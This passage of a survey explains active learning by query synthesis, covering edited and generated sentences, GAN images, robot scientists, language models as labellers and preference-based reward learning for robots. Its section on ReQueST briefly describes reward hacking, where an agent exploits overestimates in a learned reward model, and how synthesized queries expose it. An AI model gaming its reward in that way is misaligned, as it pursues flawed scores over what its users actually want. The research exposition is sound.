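When the thing a program has to recognise is very rare, it may have only a handful of real examples and no pool to search for neighbours. *Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) presents a method for such cases that starts from ten labelled sentences and edits them.

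The paper distinguishes between two spaces that earlier work had often treated as one. The *instance space* contains things people can read or look at, such as sentences. The *feature space* contains the lists of numbers that a classifier receives. A common way to turn a sentence into features is to record which words it contains and ignore their order. "Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man" then have identical features despite their different meanings, and the features "man", "dog" and "cat" alone correspond to no proper sentence. A program can always convert a sentence into features, but it usually can't convert features back into a sentence.

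Much of the trouble with invented questions arises because query algorithms calculate in the feature space, where every point is equally valid, while the labeller can only answer questions about the instance space. Zarecki and Markovitch think local queries remained mostly theoretical because Awasthi and colleagues, like Bary, altered features rather than instances. This criticism applies more to text than to the patient records, where each feature is an entry a doctor can read.

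Zarecki and Markovitch's program therefore edits the sentence directly. It replaces a noun, verb or adjective with one of the ten words closest to it in a model of word use, and keeps only edits that preserve the grammatical structure. In "I want to pet this cat", "dog" is an acceptable replacement for "cat", but "book" is not, even though it is also a noun. The program tries various edits, keeps those that make its classifier less certain, and edits the results again, typically about four times in a row. It then sends the labeller the sentences its classifier is least certain about.

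This process may change the correct label, unlike a search for synonyms. A few replacements can turn a favourable review into a nearly identical unfavourable one, and the classifier can learn from the pair which words made the difference. In a comparison of three ways of applying the edits, the search guided by uncertainty changed labels most often.

The classifiers improved on all five tasks, and in some cases the edited sentences were about as useful as additional real ones. But a program trained on each full data set labelled the sentences in place of a person, and it would have labelled any string of words. The accuracy figures therefore can't show how many of the edited sentences a person would have understood. Four replacements in a row could easily produce a grammatical but odd sentence.

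### From a point near the boundary to a picture

Generative models provide the missing way to get from the feature space back to the instance space. A generator turns a list of numbers, often about 100, into an image. The possible lists make up its *latent space*. After successful training, almost any ordinary list yields a plausible image, and similar lists yield similar images. As a program moves gradually through the latent space from an image of a 5 to an image of a 7, the strokes should bend and shift instead of fading in and out as they do with pixel averaging.

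Zhu and Bento were the first to use such a model to invent questions for image classification. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Each network improves by competing with the other. Once training is over, the program produces a question as follows:

1. It picks a random list of numbers, z, and the generator turns z into an image, G(z).
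2. The classifier gives the image a score, which is positive on one side of its boundary, negative on the other and zero on the boundary itself.
3. The program calculates how a small change to each number in z would affect the score, and adjusts z to bring the score closer to zero.
4. After many such adjustments, it shows the final image to a person, adds her label to the training data and retrains the classifier.

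Suppose the score is 0.8, and raising the first number in z by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.2. Lowering that number by 0.4 would then bring the score to about zero. The search covers only images that the generator can draw, so if the generator draws well, the person will not see static or tangles.

Image generators in 2017 did not always produce recognizable pictures. Zhu and Bento planned to use cats and dogs, but their labellers couldn't confidently identify most of the generated animals. They switched to cars and horses, which have more distinctive shapes, and told the labellers to skip images they couldn't make out. The results for cars and horses therefore come from a task chosen because people could do it.

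Zhu and Bento also repeated the 1992 task of telling 5s from 7s. When the test digits came from a different collection in another style of handwriting, the method reached 76% accuracy with 250 labels, compared with 70% for the same type of classifier trained on all 11,000 real images. When the test digits came from the same collection as the training data, accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. They suspect that the questions had become too similar. A program that selects from a pool eventually uses up the instances near its boundary and has to look elsewhere, but a generator can keep producing almost identical images.

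Mayer and Timofte repeated the experiment with a better generator and labelled the images by hand. Accuracy on the digits rose until about 350 labels and then fell. They attribute the fall to unreliable labels, because the correct answers had become very difficult to identify. On cars and horses the method did clearly worse than random selection, and they stopped at 400 labels because the labelling was so tedious.

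Both explanations for the decline may be correct, and having several people label the same images would help to distinguish between them. Mayer and Timofte's explanation is likely to hold if the 1992 images were both tangled and borderline, because a better generator would untangle the images but leave them borderline.

### Marking the point where a row of images changes

If single images near the boundary between two classes are hard to label, a program can instead show a row of images that crosses the boundary. Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, had people mark where the class changes in such a row, for example one in which a 0 gradually turns into an 8.

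Their program first converts every real image into a point in the latent space, which requires a GAN with an extra network that maps images to points. It chooses a real image that the classifier is uncertain about and draws a straight line through that image's point, at right angles to the current boundary. The generator turns evenly spaced points along the line into a row of images. The person marks where the row changes from one class to the other and also labels the chosen image. The program then looks for a boundary that passes as close as possible to all the marked points and puts the labelled images on the correct sides.

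This task is very similar to the one Lang and Baum set in 1992, which Bary found unintuitive. Huijser and van Gemert's results show how people perform on a similar task when a generator produces the images.

In the first test, ten people each marked the same 30 rows, ten for each of three tasks. They could also report seeing no change, which was the verdict for eight rows. In a second test, a human labeller answered the program's first ten questions, and Huijser and van Gemert compared the resulting classifier with one trained on ordinary labels. They repeated this 15 times. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten rounds.

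| Task | Rows out of 10 with no change | Average deviation from the group's mark | Accuracy with ordinary labels | Accuracy with boundary marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 2 | 4 images | 85% | 88% |
| 0 or 8 in photographs of house numbers | 1 | 1 image | 57% | 58% |
| Shoe or handbag | 5 | 9 images | 81% | 82% |

People agreed closely on the house numbers, so humans can sometimes find a boundary by eye. They did much worse on shoes and handbags. Huijser and van Gemert attribute this to the generator, which had not properly learned that more varied collection. It is also unclear what an object halfway between a shoe and a handbag should look like, or why anyone would have a settled view.

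To test how much disagreement the method can tolerate, Huijser and van Gemert had a program mark the boundary and added random errors to its marks. When the errors had a standard deviation of four images, the marks were no better than ordinary labels on either digit task. On the handwritten digits, people's marks also deviated by about four images on average, which leaves little margin. The simulated errors were also independent of each other. If everyone tends to see an 8 slightly too early, their errors push the boundary in the same direction and don't cancel out.

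The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for the handwritten digits, though ten questions may be too few to show the full effect. When a program answered 150 questions, boundary marks were significantly better on all three tasks. The result is still a clear improvement on 1992, when the person's clicks produced a worse classifier than asking no questions. Part of the improvement may come from collecting ordinary labels alongside the marks, which Lang and Baum's program did not do.

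Mayer and Timofte also tested this method and found it worse than all the others they tried on 5s and 7s, even though they counted a whole row as one question. The two findings are compatible because the comparisons were different. Huijser and van Gemert compared two kinds of question for a classifier that worked in the latent space, and boundary marks worked better. Mayer and Timofte compared the method with classifiers that worked directly on the pixels, which needed far fewer labels.

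A row also takes longer to judge than a single image. Huijser and van Gemert acknowledge that their method may not save any time and recommend it where annotators are paid by the task rather than by the hour. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the extra time for a related type of question. They had people sort real words by how positive they were and mark the last positive one. They also tried a simpler question, in which people picked the most positive or most negative word from a list and labelled only that one. They timed crowd workers, and used simulated annotators based on human data to estimate how many questions were needed to reach 75% accuracy.

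| Question | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking required by far the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. Both were much faster than labelling single words. Ranking would look more than twice as good as picking if judged only by the number of questions, so counting rows probably overstates the benefit of boundary marking in the same way. The words were all real, so a program can get some of the benefit of boundary questions without inventing anything.

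### Generated film reviews

Schumann and Rehbein made the most detailed comparison of invented and real questions answered by a person. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They used a variational autoencoder, a model whose encoder turns a sentence into 50 numbers and whose decoder turns 50 numbers back into a sentence, one word at a time. They trained it on sentences of up to 15 words from a pool of 1.2 million.

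The program began with two labelled examples, "good movie" and "bad movie". It found a point between the positive and negative examples in the latent space, moved sideways along the boundary, and used the decoder to turn the point it reached into a sentence. In one version, each sideways step went in a new random direction. In another, taken from Wang, Hu and colleagues, the program kept the same direction for several steps. Four more versions were included for comparison. Two calculated the same kinds of points but showed the nearest real sentence, and two chose sentences directly from the pool, one by least confidence and the other at random.

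The first author alone answered all the questions. Each of the six methods was allowed 500 questions, and he went through the procedure three times, which makes about 9,000 answers. He saw the sentences in mixed order and wasn't told which method each came from. He could skip a sentence if it was neutral or made no sense, but the skip still counted toward the 500.

| Method | Skipped | Median time | Median length | Positive labels per negative one |
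|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, random directions | 28.1% | 1.4 seconds | 4 words | 1.7 |
| Generated, same direction | 20.9% | 1.9 seconds | 5 words | 1.2 |
| Nearest real sentence, random directions | 34.2% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words | 1.9 |
| Nearest real sentence, same direction | 35.8% | 4.1 seconds | 10 words | 2.4 |
| Real, least confident | 39.0% | 4.2 seconds | 10 words | 2.1 |
| Real, random | 36.8% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words | 2.6 |

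The labeller skipped fewer of the generated sentences than of the real ones, the opposite of what the 1992 experiment would suggest. Many real sentences in film reviews express no opinion, whereas the generator produced short verdicts such as "the acting is excellent" and "a complete mess". But he used the same button to skip neutral sentences and nonsense, so the skip rates can't be used to tell how often the generated text was unreadable. Some of it contained a placeholder for an unknown word. He could still label "well done by [unknown]", but not "the plot is [unknown]".

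For a given number of questions, the nearest real sentences produced the best classifiers, judged by F1, a combined score like the one Lewis and Gale used. Sentences generated in random directions did well at first but fell behind after about 200 questions. But for a given amount of annotation time, the generated sentences had a clear advantage. At the median speed, labelling 500 of them took about 12 minutes, compared with 34 minutes for 500 real ones.

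Much of this speed probably comes from the shorter sentences, since four words take less time to read than nine or ten. A comparison with short real sentences would have shown whether generation itself made labelling faster. The annotator could probably also tell many of the generated sentences from the real ones by their brevity and placeholders, which weakens the blinding.

The version that kept to one direction had the easiest questions to answer but produced the worst classifier. It had the fewest skips and the most even balance of labels, and it collected about 396 usable labels from 500 questions, compared with 360 for the version with random directions and 316 for random real sentences. But its sentences followed a single path through the latent space, so they may have given the program a lot of information about one stretch of the boundary and little about the rest.

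Of the generated sentences that received a label, only 41% (random directions) and 51% (same direction) were new. The rest were already in the pool, written by reviewers. This helps to explain why the generated sentences were so easy to label, and it makes the experiment a weaker test of whether people can label sentences that nobody has written.

It is also unclear how close the sentences were to the boundary. A person would label "Absolutely terrible!" without hesitating. It could still be a good question if the program's prediction was uncertain, as it may well be when the program has seen only a few labels. But when Schumann and Rehbein fed the generated sentences back through the encoder, the sentences landed some distance from the points the program had chosen, so the person read only an approximation of the question the program had calculated. The approximation kept some of the intended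 value, since sentences generated from random points produced a much worse classifier.

Above all, the experiment does not address the inconsistency that people reported after 1992. It used a single annotator, so it could not measure agreement between people, and the published comparison does not include repeated answers to the same sentence. The results show that one expert could label short generated verdicts quickly, but not that he would have given the same labels a week later or that anyone else would have agreed with him about the doubtful ones.

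Language models now write fluent text of any length, so a program is no longer limited to four-word verdicts and placeholders. It could have a language model write many candidate sentences and ask people to label the ones its classifier is least certain about, much as Zarecki and Markovitch's program did with its edited sentences. That would also reduce the problem of sentences landing in the wrong place, because the program would score the finished text instead of a point in a latent space. But fluent writing doesn't resolve borderline cases, and two people may still label a well-written review differently if it is half praise and half complaint.

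## Questions put to experiments, programs and language models

Laboratory science is a natural place for query synthesis because the result of an experiment usually doesn't depend on how people define a category. Two people can disagree about whether a review that is half praise and half complaint is positive, since each has to decide what counts as positive. But if a program chooses an experiment to test whether a yeast cell will grow in a certain mixture, the result doesn't depend on anyone's concept of growth, except perhaps in marginal cases.

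### The robot scientist

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that forms hypotheses about what yeast genes do, designs experiments to test them and runs the experiments with a laboratory robot. Settles explains that an instance is a yeast mutant and a growth medium, which is a mixture of nutrients. The label is whether the mutant thrives in that medium.

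Each mutant lacks one gene. Suppose the program has to find out which of two enzymes the missing gene codes for. Yeast needs the first enzyme to make tryptophan and the second to make phenylalanine and tyrosine, and it needs all three amino acids to grow. The program adds only tryptophan to a basic medium. If the mutant grows, the gene codes for the first enzyme, because the added tryptophan replaces what the mutant can't make. If it doesn't grow, the gene codes for the second. When there are more than two candidates, one experiment rules out only some of them.

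The program also takes the cost of chemicals into account, using a rule given in *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005). For each available experiment, it estimates the total cost of reaching the answer if it starts with that one. The estimate is the price of that experiment plus the average price of the others multiplied by the expected number still needed afterwards.

Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and the other experiments cost £10 on average. A £5 experiment would divide the hypotheses into two groups of four. Two more experiments that each halve the remaining hypotheses would then identify the correct one, so the estimated total cost is 5 + 2 × 10 = £25. A £2 experiment would test a single hypothesis. It has a one in eight chance of ending the search and otherwise leaves seven hypotheses, which the rule counts as three more experiments. The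 estimated total is 2 + 7/8 × 3 × 10, or about £28. The program therefore runs the £5 experiment, while a program that always ran the cheapest experiment would run the £2 one.

In the laboratory, the 2004 system spent a third as much as a program that always ran the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as one that chose at random. Sverchkov and Craven (2017) report in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* that the system did about as well as graduate students in biology and computer science, in both cost and number of experiments.

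Those savings came from rediscovering what biologists already knew about one small part of yeast metabolism. A later robot, Adam, looked for new knowledge. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about which genes code for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence. Manual tests of three of the genes, all proposed for the same enzyme, agreed with Adam's conclusions.

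Adam had less freedom than a program that can draw any image. It could choose up to four of six substances to add, which allowed 57 media, and the robot could mix them all. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that people had engineered Adam's model of the organism, its tests, its search space and its hardware in advance. Adam never posed an unanswerable question, in part because its designers had left it no way to do so.

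### Why a strange mixture still has an answer

A case in which the machine had far more freedom suggests that the designers' precautions are only part of the explanation. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the laboratory tested 29,527 of them over six months, measuring how much protein each produced. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698. The saving doesn't measure how good the model's questions were, because the researchers also improved some of the ingredients during the work and didn't compare the model's choices with random ones.

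On one plate, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. No biochemist would have asked what that mixture produces, but the question had an answer, which was no protein at all. The answer was true but nearly worthless, like the label of a 7 assembled from tiny triangles. A blurred figure between a 5 and a 7 may have no correct label, because people apply those categories and may never have settled how to apply them to such a figure, in which case the labeller has no settled view to report.

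An experiment can still be impossible to carry out. Smith and colleagues had a program check each design against rules about volumes, available ingredients and control samples, and generated twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail. Only two faulty plates out of 480 got through, the one with the sugars and one that overfilled its wells. Such a check is feasible because people can write down what the equipment can do, which is much easier than writing down what makes a digit recognisable.

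Laboratory answers are often wrong, too. King, Young and colleagues put the noise in the first robot's growth readings at about 25%, mostly from contamination. If the errors are independent, repeating each reading several times and taking the majority would remove most of them. Repetition would work less well if contamination spread between samples, but the team could also remove the cause, and they planned a cleaner robot. Repetition and better equipment bring a reading closer to the truth, but they would not have helped the students who were evenly split over whether chess is a sport.

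Even growth has borderline cases. Most genes have graded effects, so a mutant may grow slowly rather than not at all. Researchers can then measure the growth rate, as Adam did by recording growth curves, without deciding what counts as "growth".

A program can draw a false conclusion from a true answer. One of Adam's strongest results linked a gene called BCY1 to the enzyme glutaminase. The experiment reliably showed that the mutant grew differently, but biologists already knew of another function of BCY1 that could explain the difference, so the growth result did not establish the link to glutaminase.

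### What a simulated oracle hides

Much of the research on query synthesis has used a third kind of oracle, a program that stands in for the person. Zarecki and Markovitch used classifiers as "artificial experts" to label their edited sentences. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 86.2% to 94.5%, depending on the task, but these were measured on real sentences from the data sets. They don't show how well the classifiers labelled the edited sentences, which were the only ones the method queried.

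Zarecki and Markovitch had meant to compare their method with a small neural network that writes sentences, but they left out its results because its output, such as "x this film.", was incomprehensible. They found this out by reading the sentences. The artificial expert would have labelled "x this film." positive or negative without flagging that it made no sense.

For hate speech detection, the expert looked only at which words a sentence contained, so it would give the same label if someone shuffled the words into nonsense. The experts were presumably also perfectly consistent, since a trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input. A test with such an oracle can show that a program learns from the answers it gets, but it leaves out both problems that people reported after 1992, meaningless questions and inconsistent answers.

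Zarecki and Markovitch defend the choice by pointing out that every run of the program produces different sentences, so people would have to start labelling afresh each time. Their argument holds up to a point. One of their experiments compared three ways of editing on five data sets, with 20 runs of each and 50 sentences per run, or 15,000 sentences in all. Schumann and Rehbein's annotator took about four seconds to label a real sentence. At that speed the labelling would take about 17 hours, and the researchers would have to repeat it after any change to the method. The problem is worse in biology. Sverchkov and Craven note that running a series of real experiments just to test a way of choosing them is usually impractical, so researchers simulate the organism or reuse old results.

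A simulation can mislead even when every question has an answer. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues (2001), in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics*, tested a forerunner of the robot scientist on simulated yeast. Its choices cost about 100,000 times less than random ones, compared with 100 times less in the later laboratory work. In the simulation, always running the cheapest experiment cost less than the program's strategy, though it took 10 days instead of 4 to reach 80% accuracy. In the laboratory, that strategy cost three times as much as the program's. The two studies may have measured cost at different levels of accuracy, so the simulation may not account for the whole discrepancy. Still, anyone relying on it would have expected the wrong strategy to be cheaper. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2025) returned to simulation in *Boolean matrix logic programming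 for active learning of gene functions*. They report a 90% saving on nutrients over random experiments for a bacterium with 1,515 modelled genes, so far with synthetic labels only.

To find out whether the questions make sense, researchers could have the simulated oracle label the sentences during training and then show people a sample of them. They might take 200 invented sentences, half from early in the runs and half from late, and mix them with 200 real ones of similar length. Five people would label them all twice, two weeks apart, with separate buttons for "makes no sense" and "could be either". That is 4,000 answers, or less than five hours of labelling in total. If 10% of the invented sentences were meaningless, researchers could estimate that share to within about four percentage points from a sample of 200. They could then make the simulated oracle abstain and err as often as the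 people did, run the experiment again and see how much of the benefit remained.

Human checks of this kind can find many faulty questions. In *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo write 41,843 multiple-choice questions about photographs. Four members of the team compared every question with its photograph, then deleted 45% of the questions, corrected 11% and kept 44% unchanged. A simulated oracle would have answered all 41,843. The team's standard was strict, since exactly one of five options had to be right, and newer models would probably write better questions.

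### Language models as labellers

A language model is a more promising substitute for a person than a classifier trained for one task, because it can read an instruction such as "say so if the question makes no sense" and can decline to answer. However, it may not decline at the right times.

Tong and colleagues tested this with 27 models that can read images. Every question offered "None of the above" as its last option. In one version, they replaced each photograph with random noise, so "None of the above" was the only defensible answer. The 20 open-source models tested on this version, all fairly small, still picked a specific option for nearly half of the questions. The larger models were also unreliable on ordinary photographs. When none of the specific options was right, the two models with the best overall scores recognised this only about half the time. Five human annotators rejected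 wrong options considerably more reliably than any of the models, although they were no better at recognising what was in the pictures.

Tong and colleagues then told the open-source models to choose "None of the above" if the visual evidence was insufficient.

| Average of 20 open-source models | Ordinary instructions | Told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "none" when it was right | 25.7% | 37.4% |
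| Chose "none" when another option was right | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| All answers correct | 64.7% | 60.6% |

The models abstained more often, but they did not get better at telling when to abstain. A measure of that ability, which does not depend on how readily a model abstains, fell from 1.15 to 1.02. Similarly, when Hampton and colleagues let students answer "maybe" to questions about categories, the students' other answers were no more consistent.

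It can also be hard to tell whether a model has abstained when it answers in writing. For *AbstentionBench (2025)*, a test of models on unanswerable questions, three researchers sorted 300 responses into full abstentions, partial abstentions and answers, and had to meet to settle their disagreements. A learning program that receives a hedged reply needs a rule for converting it to a label or recording the label as missing.

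Language models do better at flagging borderline texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with three doctoral students in political science and a group of crowd workers, all labelling the same texts by the same written rules. Models and people agreed more on the tasks where people agreed more with each other, and the disagreements fell largely on the same texts. The paper recommends using disagreement between models to find borderline cases for people to review. A program that invents questions could do the same before asking a human labeller. The method would miss a meaningless question if all the models answered it the same way, so the program would also need to include some deliberately meaningless questions to measure how often this happens.

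A single model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a case is borderline. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models classified conditions by whether an automatic verifier could check them. On contested conditions, different models confidently gave opposite answers, and the same model changed its answer when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning. The paper concludes that the models were unreliable, arguing that real ambiguity would have made them all uncertain. The disagreement between models is doubtful evidence for this, because an ambiguous category can also lead labellers to contradict each other confidently. The students who disagreed about chess, for example, mostly held to their own answers. The reversals are stronger evidence of unreliability, and they mean that a program learning from such a model would be learning partly from the wording of its own questions.

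The best models now label difficult but real examples more accurately than most people. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) collected 174 uses of "they" from Reddit and asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to label the number of each, for instance whether it meant one person or several. The best model, Kimi K3, matched the reference labels 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. Only one person beat the model, with 95.7%. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) also found that models labelled some classes of evaluative language in TED talks better than non-expert annotators did.

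These scores count any label that differs from the reference as an error, which is reasonable only if the categories are sound. Hartmann read the human annotators' reasoning on the cases they disagreed about, and some of it revealed inconsistencies in the labelling scheme. A program that invents borderline cases will often run into such flaws, and a labeller that just picks the most likely category would leave them uncorrected.

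## Robots and reward learners that ask about invented behaviour, from 2012

How fast a table-clearing robot should move, and how far it should stay from people, depend on the preferences of the person it works for. She is the authority on those preferences, so there are no reference labels like those Hartmann had for pronouns. The robot can learn them by showing her invented behaviour, either as a real movement or as a simulated clip, and asking what she thinks of it. This is a form of query synthesis in which the instance is a movement and the label is her approval, her score or her choice between two options.

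### How people rate a robot's questions

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught three skills to a humanoid robot called Simon. For each skill, a person guided Simon's arm through the movement twice and then asked whether it had any questions. Simon asked two scripted questions, both of the same one of three types. In a label query, it performed a movement and asked whether that was right. In a demonstration query, it held its arm in a new starting position and asked the person to show the skill from there. In a feature query, it asked about one aspect of the task. At the end, the participants voted on which type was smartest and which was easiest to answer.

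| Type | Example | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Votes for smartest | Votes for easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Can I pour cereal like this? | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | Can you show me how to add salt from here? | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | Can I pour at different heights? | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

The differences in ease were not statistically significant. Simon also asked only label queries about cereal and only feature queries about soda, so the skills may account for some of the differences. The preference for feature queries does match how people learn. In a separate experiment, 12 people learned tasks from videos and could ask anything, and 82% of their questions were about features.

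Label queries showed an advantage of invented behaviour. In one query, Simon poured the cereal correctly from a direction that no participant had demonstrated. Participants had probably avoided that direction because it was hard to bend the arm that way by hand. Teachers tend to demonstrate what is easy to demonstrate, which may be only part of what they would accept.

Simon's arm could make only physically possible movements, so the robot could never show anyone the equivalent of two superimposed digits. But its questions sometimes left out a fact that people needed. One person could not say yes or no to pouring at different heights because "it depended". Another said yes to a question but wrote afterwards that the answer held only for a full box of cereal, so Simon would have learned a rule without that condition. People may also not answer at all. Cakmak and Thomaz had found in earlier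 work that teachers sometimes ignored questions they considered bad.

### Comparing two invented movements

A yes or no gives little information about how good a movement is, and people find it hard to give a movement a numerical score. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, instead showed people two movements and asked which they preferred. The program tries to learn a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour as the person would. In the simplest version, the formula multiplies each of a few features of a movement, such as speed and distance from other cars, by a weight and adds up the results. The weights represent the person's preferences.

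The program composes both movements itself, within the physical limits of the car or robot. It chooses the pair by a method called volume removal. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, each answer makes some of those points unlikely, and the program searches for the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the space. In simulated driving, it learned the reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not synthesise them.

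Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that volume removal can choose questions that people can't answer reliably. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate, and her favourite speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The program may have her choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A reliable answer would eliminate half of the possible speeds, as in the halving search, but she can't tell the two movements apart.

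Volume removal scores a question by how evenly the program predicts the answers will split, averaged over all the preferences the person might have. A question that offers two identical movements gets the highest possible score, because the person has to pick at random and the predicted split is exactly even. Bıyık and colleagues proved this and concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to return a different one.

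### The learner's uncertainty and the person's

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with *information gain*, which can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preferences)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew her preferences, which is her own uncertainty when she answers. H is entropy, measured in bits. When she chooses between two options and picks one with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is 95% certain has 0.29 bits.

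With identical options, neither the robot nor she can predict her answer, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Now suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to be cautious or impatient. There is a 95% probability that she will choose the slower movement if she is cautious, or the faster one if she is impatient. The robot still can't predict her answer, but she will be fairly sure of it in either case, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

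The same calculation works for the arm's speed. Assume that her reward falls by 1 for every metre per second by which a movement's speed differs from her favourite speed. In the choice model that Bıyık and colleagues used, she picks an option with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its reward minus the other option's.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's average uncertainty | Information gain |
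|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical movements | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 3 or 7 metres per second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Two hypotheses, opposite answers at 95% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Volume removal gives all four questions the same score. Both questions about speed divide the range at 5, but the one with widely separated options yields about a hundred times as much information. Someone whose favourite speed is 2 would choose 4.9 over 5.1 in only 55% of cases, but would choose 3 over 7 in 98% of cases.

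Comparisons therefore partly avoid the problem in the 1992 experiment, where the search led to images on the boundary. With a comparison, a program can put the dividing point wherever it is needed and keep both options well away from it.

Moving the two options further apart stops helping once the midpoint between them is close to the labeller's favourite. If she likes 4.9 best, she will choose 3 over 7 only 55% of the time, because the two are almost equally far from what she wants. This fits Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, where choosing questions by information gain reduced wrong answers mainly among the early questions.

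Fifteen people tested the method in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 tested it on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options in these questions apart, and they preferred the behaviour the program learned from them.

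The study measured how easy people found the questions and how much they liked the result, but not whether they would have given the same answers again. The counts of wrong answers come only from simulated users, whose errors followed the same choice model that the program used to select its questions. That model assumes errors are independent, so it cannot represent a person who consistently misreads a certain kind of clip.

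Bıyık and colleagues also tried adding an "About Equal" option. With it, simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, and both methods of choosing questions learned faster. But the simulated users chose the option according to a formula based on the difference in reward. In Hampton and colleagues' study, students given a "maybe" option were no more consistent in their other answers. The participants in the robot study had to choose one movement or the other, so that study doesn't show how the option affects people.

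Because every question takes up someone's time, the program can subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it should stop asking when even the best question's penalty exceeds its information gain. The penalty can also steer the program towards pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret.

The basic formula doesn't account for whether the options make sense. By the calculation above, a choice between 0 and 10 metres per second scores 0.76 bits, more than any question in the table, even though a robot moving at 0 metres per second will never reach the plate.

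### Behaviour too dangerous to try

A learner that asks about its own past behaviour has to do something dangerous before it can find out that the person objects. A program that chooses its questions from recordings of careful drivers can ask about few crashes or none. Lewis and Gale could start their program with three examples of a rare category of news story without harming anyone, but collecting more real crashes means causing them. The strongest practical argument for invented questions is that real examples of dangerous behaviour are scarce and harmful to collect.

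Siddharth Reddy and colleagues built a method on this argument and called it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". As DeepMind (2019) explained, the user first judges only hypothetical behaviour, and the agent acts in the real environment only once the program has learned to predict rewards and unsafe states. The method works as follows:

1. The program trains a generative model of the environment on recorded behaviour, such as random movements or safe demonstrations. The model can produce starting situations and predict what each action leads to.
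2. The program searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result would make a useful question.
3. The user labels the resulting clip, and a neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict her labels.
4. After enough rounds, the program deploys an agent that chooses its actions by the rewards the model predicts.

Working out exactly how useful an answer would be takes too much computing, so the search in step 2 uses four simpler objectives.

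| The program looks for behaviour that ... | Why the label is useful |
|---|---|
| has the highest predicted reward | It exposes bad behaviour that the agent would have pursued |
| has the lowest predicted reward | It confirms a danger or reveals that the agent would have avoided something harmless |
| divides several copies of the reward model | It settles a point on which the labels so far leave room for disagreement |
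| differs most from the clips already labelled | It covers situations that no question has touched |

The disagreement objective works much like query by committee. The two objectives based on predicted reward can also catch confident mistakes, such as when Cohn and colleagues' single network missed a whole triangle and never queried it. Such mistakes matter a great deal in a reward model because an agent that seeks high predicted reward will tend to find the places where the prediction is too high, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

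A search for extreme clips can drift into nonsense, so ReQueST includes a weight for realism, λ. The program looks for the clip with the highest value of

J(clip) + λ × log p(clip)

where J is one of the four objectives and p is the clip's probability according to the model of the environment. Suppose an ordinary clip has a J of 0.3 and a log-probability of −10, while a bizarre one has 0.9 and −40. With λ at 0.01, the ordinary clip scores 0.2 and the bizarre one 0.5, so the user sees the bizarre one. With λ at 0.05, the scores are −0.2 and −1.1, and she sees the ordinary one.

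A weight that favours probable clips can still let through accidents, even though they are improbable, because the model of the environment predicts what follows from an action, not how likely anyone is to take it. A clip of a car that turns sharply and leaves the road can score well on realism, but not one in which the car vanishes after the turn. The weight therefore spares the user many meaningless clips without hiding the dangerous ones. It doesn't help with borderline cases, such as a realistic clip of a car passing a cyclist at a distance that only some people would call safe.

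Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task and a car-racing video game. Its reward models worked better than those of earlier methods when the agent started from situations unlike those in training. The models also learned to recognise unsafe states before the agent had acted, and the questions exposed reward hacking in time to correct it. But a program supplied all the labels, so the experiments could not show whether people would understand the clips.

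### Human judgements of imagined clips

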